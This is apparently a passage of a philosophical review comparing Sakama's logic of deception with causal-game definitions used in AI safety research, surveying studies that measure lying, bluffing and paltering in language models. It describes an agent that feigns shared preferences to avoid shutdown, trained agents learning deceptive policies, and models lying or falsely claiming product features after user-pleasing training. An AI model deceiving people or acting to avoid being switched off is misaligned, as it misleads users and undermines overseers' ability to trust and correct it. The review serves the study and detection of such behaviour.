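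The links can be of different types. If b has no opinion about σ and repeats it as gossip, b deceives c by bluffing. If b sees through a and repeats the lie to harm c, b deceives c by lying. Most people would then blame b, who chose to deceive c. The comparison with silence gives the same result in both cases, because c would have avoided the false belief if a had said nothing.

A false statement can also deceive a third party who overhears it, without anyone passing it on. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Mickey says on the telephone that "the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow", to mislead the FBI agents he thinks are listening. He is not lying to the agents, according to the traditional definition, because he is not addressing them. But if they believe him, he has deceived them.

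### Deceiving oneself

For self-deception, Sakama lets one person be both speaker and hearer. The credulity rule for the car buyer applies only if the hearer does not already believe ¬σ. A liar does believe ¬σ, so under this rule nobody can make himself believe σ by lying to himself. Bluffing can work because a bluffer does not believe ¬σ. If an investor has no idea whether his savings are safe and keeps telling himself that they are, then under the rule he comes to believe it.

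The traditional view treats self-deception as lying to oneself. In *Paradoxes of Self-Deception and the Multiple Aspects of the Self-Concept*, Kanasugi (2012) describes this as someone who wants P to be true intentionally bringing himself to believe P despite already believing not-P. A growing number of philosophers have abandoned this view because it leads to two paradoxes. As usually stated, the first is that the person would have to believe both P and not-P at once, and the second is that a plan to deceive oneself should fail because the victim knows the plan.

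Sakama quotes the philosopher Raphael Demos, who wrote that self-deception involves "an inner conflict, perhaps the existence of contradiction". The logic can represent this conflict directly if the modeller leaves out the rule against contradictory beliefs. The agent can then believe both φ and ¬φ without believing everything, and the theory remains consistent. But the modeller can no longer assume that agents are consistent, an assumption that also kept lying and truthful telling separate.

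Time stamps can allow for self-deception without contradictory beliefs. Someone who dreads a meeting on Tuesday writes "Thursday" in his diary, counting on his bad memory. By the weekend he has forgotten the real date, so when he checks the diary he believes φ, that the meeting is on Thursday. He believed ¬φ when he wrote the entry, but he never believes both at the same time. Persistence rules would carry the old belief forward, so the logic needs a separate rule for forgetting. Sakama mentions Brian McLaughlin's term "self-induced deception", which fits this case well. But it is doubtful that people usually mean this by self-deception, since the man no longer has an inner conflict by the time he believes φ.

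Sakama also cites the logician Andrew Jones, who describes a group of "self-deception positions" in a logic called KD. This logic forbids contradictory beliefs but does not assume that people know their own minds. It therefore allows, for example,

B_a ¬φ ∧ B_a B_a φ

where a man believes that his business is failing and also believes that he believes it to be sound. BIC rules this out. In BIC a man who believes ¬φ also believes that he believes ¬φ. He would then believe that he held both φ and ¬φ, and since the logic makes that impossible, he would be believing a contradiction after all.

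Treating one person as both deceiver and deceived is itself disputed. Scott-Kakures (2012), in *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?*, argues that deception between two people is no model for the control that self-deceivers supposedly have over their own beliefs. This objection is stronger against an account that requires intention than against Sakama's basic definition, which does not require it. But the basic definition has another problem. Even the minimal description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* includes a motive and evidence against the belief. Someone who copies down a telephone number wrongly and later relies on the note has caused himself to have a false belief, but he had no motive for it, and nobody would call him self-deceived.

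### Must the deceiver mean to deceive?

Sakama defines intentional deception as deception accompanied by the speaker's intent to deceive. It requires success, which distinguishes it from attempted deception. An intent to deceive requires both that a intend b to believe φ, written I_a^t B_b^{t+1} φ, and that a believe φ to be false. Adding only the first condition to the basic definition would wrongly include the passer-by with the timetable, who intends the traveller to believe the departure time and does not know it is wrong. Fowler and colleagues quote Mahon's definition of deceiving, which includes both conditions: to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

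The phrase "accompanied by" raises another difficulty. Suppose the seller plans to persuade the buyer that the car has never been in an accident. Before he can start, the buyer overhears him on the telephone praising a different car as accident-free, and thinks he means this one. The seller had the intention and his words caused the false belief, but he deceived the buyer by accident. O'Neill's formula had a similar fault. Sakama's logic can repair this one with a rule that makes the intention a cause of the utterance. One can then check whether the buyer would still have believed φ without the intention.

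Mahon thinks the basic definition should have included intention from the start, and Heidenreich finds that most philosophers agree. "She deceived me" is normally an accusation, but if deception doesn't require intention, it also applies to people who have done nothing wrong. If a misread notice starts a rumour that a hundred honest people repeat, each of them who is believed counts as a deceiver. Fowler and colleagues give the example of a 2015 internet picture of a striped dress that some people saw as white and gold and others as black and blue. Whoever posted the picture presumably caused many false beliefs about the dress's colours.

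The philosopher Jonathan Adler is among those who hold that deception need not be intentional. There are good reasons for this view from the hearer's side. Igor's visitor is just as wrong about where Madam is as he would be if Igor had meant to fool him, and he has the same reason to be careful next time. The complaint "You deceived me without meaning to" also makes sense, which it should not if intention were part of the meaning of "deceive". Heidenreich keeps intention as a condition but calls its absence from one rival definition "only a minor problem", because philosophers dispute whether it is required.

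Sakama puts intentional deception in a separate class. Readers who agree with Mahon can reserve the word "deception" for that class, and they lose nothing by doing so once the two repairs above are made. A logic that began with intentional deception would work less well, because it would not cover the case of Igor's visitor. A broad definition is also easier to apply to machines, whose intentions are hard to establish.

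The passer-by with the timetable is harder to accept as a deceiver. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines deceiving as "to cause to believe what is false", which Mahon rejects as too simple, partly because it includes people who share the false belief they spread. Fowler and colleagues prefer another of Mahon's definitions, which doesn't require intention but does require that the deceiver does not believe the false sentence p is true. They consider it the closest to Sakama's 2015 account. Sakama's 2021 wording is closer to the dictionary's definition.

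In Sakama's logic, the missing requirement is a single extra condition, that agent a does not believe φ at time t (¬B_a^t φ). Where σ and φ are the same sentence, lying and bluffing already satisfy this condition if agents are consistent, and so does omission. Adding it would exclude only some cases of truthful telling. The passer-by and everyone who honestly passed on the rumour would no longer count as deceivers, but Igor and Mary still would.

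## How does it compare with definitions of deception used for AI?

Someone applying Sakama's definition to a car seller can ask him what he believed, or find the repair bill in his desk. The beliefs of an AI agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error are harder to establish, because nobody wrote them into it and its own account of them may be wrong. Researchers at Imperial College London have therefore tried to define deception in terms of what agents do and what they would have done if they had known more.

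### Belief and intention as behaviour

In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) initially defined deception without referring to belief or intention. Their main example is an AI agent that a human may switch off. The agent has a 50% chance of sharing the human's preferences, and only the agent knows whether it does. It gains 1 point by helping if it shares them, or by not helping if it doesn't, but it gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human switches it off. The human would switch off an unhelpful agent, so the agent always helps, and the human leaves it on.

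They conclude that the agent has an incentive to deceive the human about its preferences, because it influences the human only through what its behaviour suggests about those preferences, and the human would act differently if they saw the preferences directly. This definition covers lies of omission, and even denying someone information that the agent itself lacks. It is broader than Sakama's, since people can act differently because they lack information, without believing anything false.

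Ward (2022), in *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, moved closer to the philosophers, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from Thomas Carson's definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not believe to be true. A structural causal game is a graph whose arrows show what influences what. Some of its variables are matters of chance, some are agents' decisions and some are agents' payoffs. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes. With a as the possible deceiver and b as the possible victim, the definitions are:

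- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ was false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for deciding as it did, so that it would have decided otherwise had the outcome been certain anyway.
- Agent a deceives b about φ if a intends to bring about b's decision, b believes φ, φ is false, and a does not believe φ.

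They try this on a war game. Agent a is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only a knows which. Agent a defends or retreats, then b sees this and either attacks or holds back. Agent b gets 1 point for attacking a weak opponent or not attacking a strong one. Agent a gets 2 points if b does not attack, and another point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. If b attacks whenever a retreats, a weak a gets 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending. So a always defends and b never attacks, and neither could do better by changing only its own policy.

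All the conditions hold when a is weak. If b could see a's strength, b would attack if a were weak and hold back if a were strong. In the real game b holds back, just as it would if it knew that a was strong, so b falsely believes that a is strong. If b were never going to attack, a would have retreated and collected 3 points, so a defends in order to stop the attack. Because a defends whether it is strong or weak, its decision does not respond to φ, which means that a does not believe that it is strong.

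That last step is a little strange because it also applies when a is strong. In that case, a can see that it is strong but, by this definition, does not believe it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which uses the same conditions, says more carefully that if an agent would act the same way whether φ was true or false, its belief about φ can't be identified from its behaviour.

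| | Sakama | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is a belief? | An indivisible proposition that the modeller writes into the theory | A way of acting, compared with how the agent would act if it knew |
| What is causing? | A rule gives b's belief a cause, and without the utterance the belief is absent | Agent a's decision influences b's decision, and a chose it for that reason |
| Must a intend it? | Only in intentional deception, where a aims at b's belief | Always, and a aims at b's decision |
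| Must b's belief be false? | Yes | Yes |
| What about silence? | A separate type, deception by omission | One of the options open to a |

### The car seller and the honest mistake

The war game becomes the car sale if we change the names. Suppose nine cars in ten have no accident damage, and the seller knows whether his is damaged. He gains 2 points from a sale and 1 from telling the truth. The buyer gains 1 point by buying an undamaged car or refusing a damaged one. The seller then calls every car undamaged, and the buyer buys. When the car is damaged, the seller has deceived the buyer under Ward and colleagues' definition. Sakama's definition also counts this as deception by lying if we assume the credulity rule.

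The two definitions still differ about what the seller caused. At those odds the buyer would have bought the car even if the seller had said nothing. If the modeller takes this to mean that the buyer already believed the car was undamaged, the seller's words changed nothing compared with silence, which clears him. The causal game instead compares what he did with an honest policy, under which he would have admitted the accident and lost the sale. This seems the better comparison here, since silence would not have worked if the buyer had asked.

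But the conditions in the causal game also have a gap, because they can count someone as a deceiver who did not cause the false belief. Suppose the buyer trusts an old advertisement, ignores everything the seller says about the car's history, and cares about the price. The seller knows about the accident and offers a discount, which he would not have done for an undamaged car or for a buyer who had already decided to buy. He intends the buyer's decision, the buyer falsely believes that the car is undamaged, and the seller does not believe it. Under these conditions he has deceived the buyer, although the advertisement alone produced the false belief. Ward and colleagues explain that something must have caused the false belief, but the condition as they word it does not require that the deceiver caused it. In Sakama's logic the seller has not deceived the buyer, because nothing he said or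 left unsaid would have changed the buyer's mind.

The two accounts differ more clearly on honest mistakes. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 per cent of the time wrongly calls a ball in, and the player believes the call. Ward and colleagues do not count this as deception because the umpire believed it too, but Sakama classes it as deception by truthful telling. The accounts differ in the same way on a seller who relies on a service record that leaves out the accident.

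However, the seller avoids counting as a deceiver in the causal game only if he would have spoken differently had he known the truth. Suppose another seller has read the same record and believes it, but would call any car undamaged to sell it. Because he would say the same thing whatever the truth was, he does not count as believing what he says. If he would also have preferred to be honest had the sale been certain, he counts as having deceived the buyer, even though he said what he believed. Most people would probably say that he was ready to deceive the buyer, not that he did. Sakama's logic describes him better because it can include his belief regardless of what he would have said without it.

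In another case, one submarine sends another the correct location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine comes to believe a wrong location. Sakama's basic definition counts this as deception, while Ward and colleagues exclude it because the sender did not intend the result. Adding the condition that a does not believe φ would exclude the umpire but not this case, because the sender never believed the garbled location. To exclude it, the definition would have to require intention.

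The intention requirement also matters for the former colleague who knew about the applicant's criminal record and never called the employer. In a causal game, the colleague deceives the employer only if he kept quiet to influence the hiring. The applicant kept quiet to get the job, so the applicant is still a deceiver.

### Do learning agents need a different definition?

A definition in terms of behaviour is useful in practice because a program can check it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund wrote such a program for *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). It goes through every possible starting situation of a small game and reports whether a policy deceives in any of them. They tried it on the war game and on a betting game where b has to guess a number from 0 to 2 that only a can see. Agent a usually gains when b guesses right, but one time in ten it gains more if b guesses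 the next number (or 0 after 2).

Without a safeguard, agent a learned the deceptive policy in both games. One safeguard removed a's influence on b during training. With it, agent a was honest in the war game but learned nothing in the betting game, where it could gain only by influencing b. The other safeguard, called shielding, used the checking program to reject deceptive policies, and agent a learned the best honest policy in both games. Sahbane and colleagues admit that the games are simplistic and that checking every situation might become intractable in larger ones.

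Ward and colleagues, together with Tom Everitt, presented a fuller version, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, at NeurIPS in 2023. Its main technical result is a set of criteria for deception based on the game's graph. Their experiments used its results to mitigate deception in agents trained by reward and in language models. The language models' goal was to be evaluated as truthful, which can differ from telling the truth when the evaluator is mistaken.

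Ward and colleagues list Sakama's 2021 paper among the symbolic definitions they consider insufficient for learning agents. They argue this only briefly, and mostly refer to work on agents that programmers design around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The difficulty is that to use Sakama's logic, a modeller must write down that the seller believes ¬σ, and a trained neural network doesn't contain explicit statements of belief like this.

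This is a good reason not to use the logic as a detector, but a weaker objection to Sakama's definition. The definition still specifies what researchers have to establish before they call a system deceptive: what the system asserted, whether it believed what it asserted, whether the hearer came to believe something false, and whether the assertion caused that false belief. Researchers could use the behavioural test to decide whether B_a^t ¬σ belongs in the theory. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this test also has limits, since behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions, and treating belief as all or nothing loses precision.

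In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a dog whines at the door and its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet. The whining doesn't show whether the dog has any idea of what its owner believes, since it may simply have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. The dog probably still meets the conditions for deception in a causal game, because it would not whine if the door were already open, it whines whether or not it needs the toilet, and the owner acts on a false belief. If whining counts as an utterance, the dog also fits Sakama's basic definition. But a dog that has only learned that whining gets it into the garden does not fit his definition of intentional deception, which requires the deceiver to aim at the hearer's belief and not just at getting the door opened. This difference matters for AI because the paper is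 specifically about detecting systems that act on beliefs about how their targets will react.

### What do recent studies measure?

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether language models lie, without testing whether anyone believes the lie. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first record what a model says about the fact in a situation where a false statement would be useful. Then they ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and take a consistent answer as its belief. If the earlier statement contradicts this belief, they count the statement as a lie. Among ten leading models of the time, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across a wider group, models trained with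 more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

The benchmark covers the speaker's belief and the statement. A true statement, like the one about the last train, still counts as a lie if the model believed it was false. Ren and colleagues build intention into the examples, by choosing situations in which the model's answer could plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking for it. They leave out omissions, and they record separately the cases where a model has no consistent belief, which would include Sakama's bluffing. The score doesn't take any hearer's belief into account, so it doesn't measure how often a model's lies deceive anyone.

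Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, are more interested in speakers who do not care. They estimate a model's belief in a statement as a probability p, and set y to 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and to 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim over many statements. An index near 0 means that the claims follow the model's beliefs or systematically reverse them, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training that rewarded the models for satisfying users.

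The index describes a whole set of answers, while Sakama classifies one utterance at a time. The index therefore measures something different from bullshit in the 2015 logic or bluffing in the 2021 one. For example, a model that is certain about every fact and answers at random would score close to 1, yet each of its answers would be either a lie or truthful.

Another of their experiments comes closer. An assistant based on Llama-3-8b describes products to customers who want a particular feature. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 per cent of cases before the training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. In Sakama's terms, this is the speaker's part of bluffing. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still claimed that the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before the training and 67.9 per cent afterwards.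 Those claims look like lies.

Liang and colleagues also related the value of customers' decisions to four kinds of misleading talk. After the training, the largest loss went with paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as Mary did when John asked about Valentino. That loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of value to the customer. This is indirect evidence of an effect on hearers, because a bad purchase doesn't prove a false belief, and the analysis compares different conversations, not the same conversation with and without the misleading remark. An AI judge also decided which answers counted as paltering. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases across the four kinds, although the raters often disagreed among themselves.

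*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies language models playing the game *Among Us* and defines deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. This definition also involves the hearer. Votes are easier to count than beliefs, but a player may vote with the majority without believing the accusation.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines an AI system as deceptive if its signals lead someone to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system, whatever its intentions. This is close to Sakama's basic definition with a benefit requirement added. The requirement is a poor substitute for intention, because it excludes the passer-by with the old timetable, who gains nothing, but not the honestly mistaken car seller, who gets his sale. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, requires both an intention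 and an ulterior goal. On his wording, though, the deceiver only has to believe that the claim is false, so the lie about the last train would count as deception.

Intention is the hardest condition to test. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can produce deceptive outcomes from whether deception explains why the model chose its behaviour. Definitions based on effects may be good enough for classifying risks, but they do not cover the model's reasons, and neither does Sakama's basic definition. Covering them would require adding the rule that makes the speaker's intention a cause of the utterance, and then finding evidence that the rule is true of the model.

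### Who has used the 2021 paper?

Icard and Fervari's *Beyond the Spell* presents a logic of misdirection that covers what people see as well as what they believe. They use it to model the French Drop, a trick in which a magician pretends to pass a coin from one hand to the other. Like van Ditmarsch, they treat a deceptive act as an update. They discuss Sakama's earlier work on lying, bluffing and withholding information at some length, but cite the 2021 paper only in their conclusion. Their logic assumes that misdirection is always intentional, and they suggest Sakama's logic as one of several that might help to formalise the intention. They leave open whether the two logics would fit together.

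Ward and colleagues cite Sakama's paper once, in their list of symbolic definitions, and build on Carson instead. Liang and colleagues do not cite it, although their experiment with the missing product information is nearly a test of bluffing. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, a 2026 paper by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, cites neither Sakama nor Ward. It presents a causal model of deception, illustrated with the party game Mafia, in which a player can spread misinformation about a fact without changing the fact. Anyone who then investigates the fact sees the false version.
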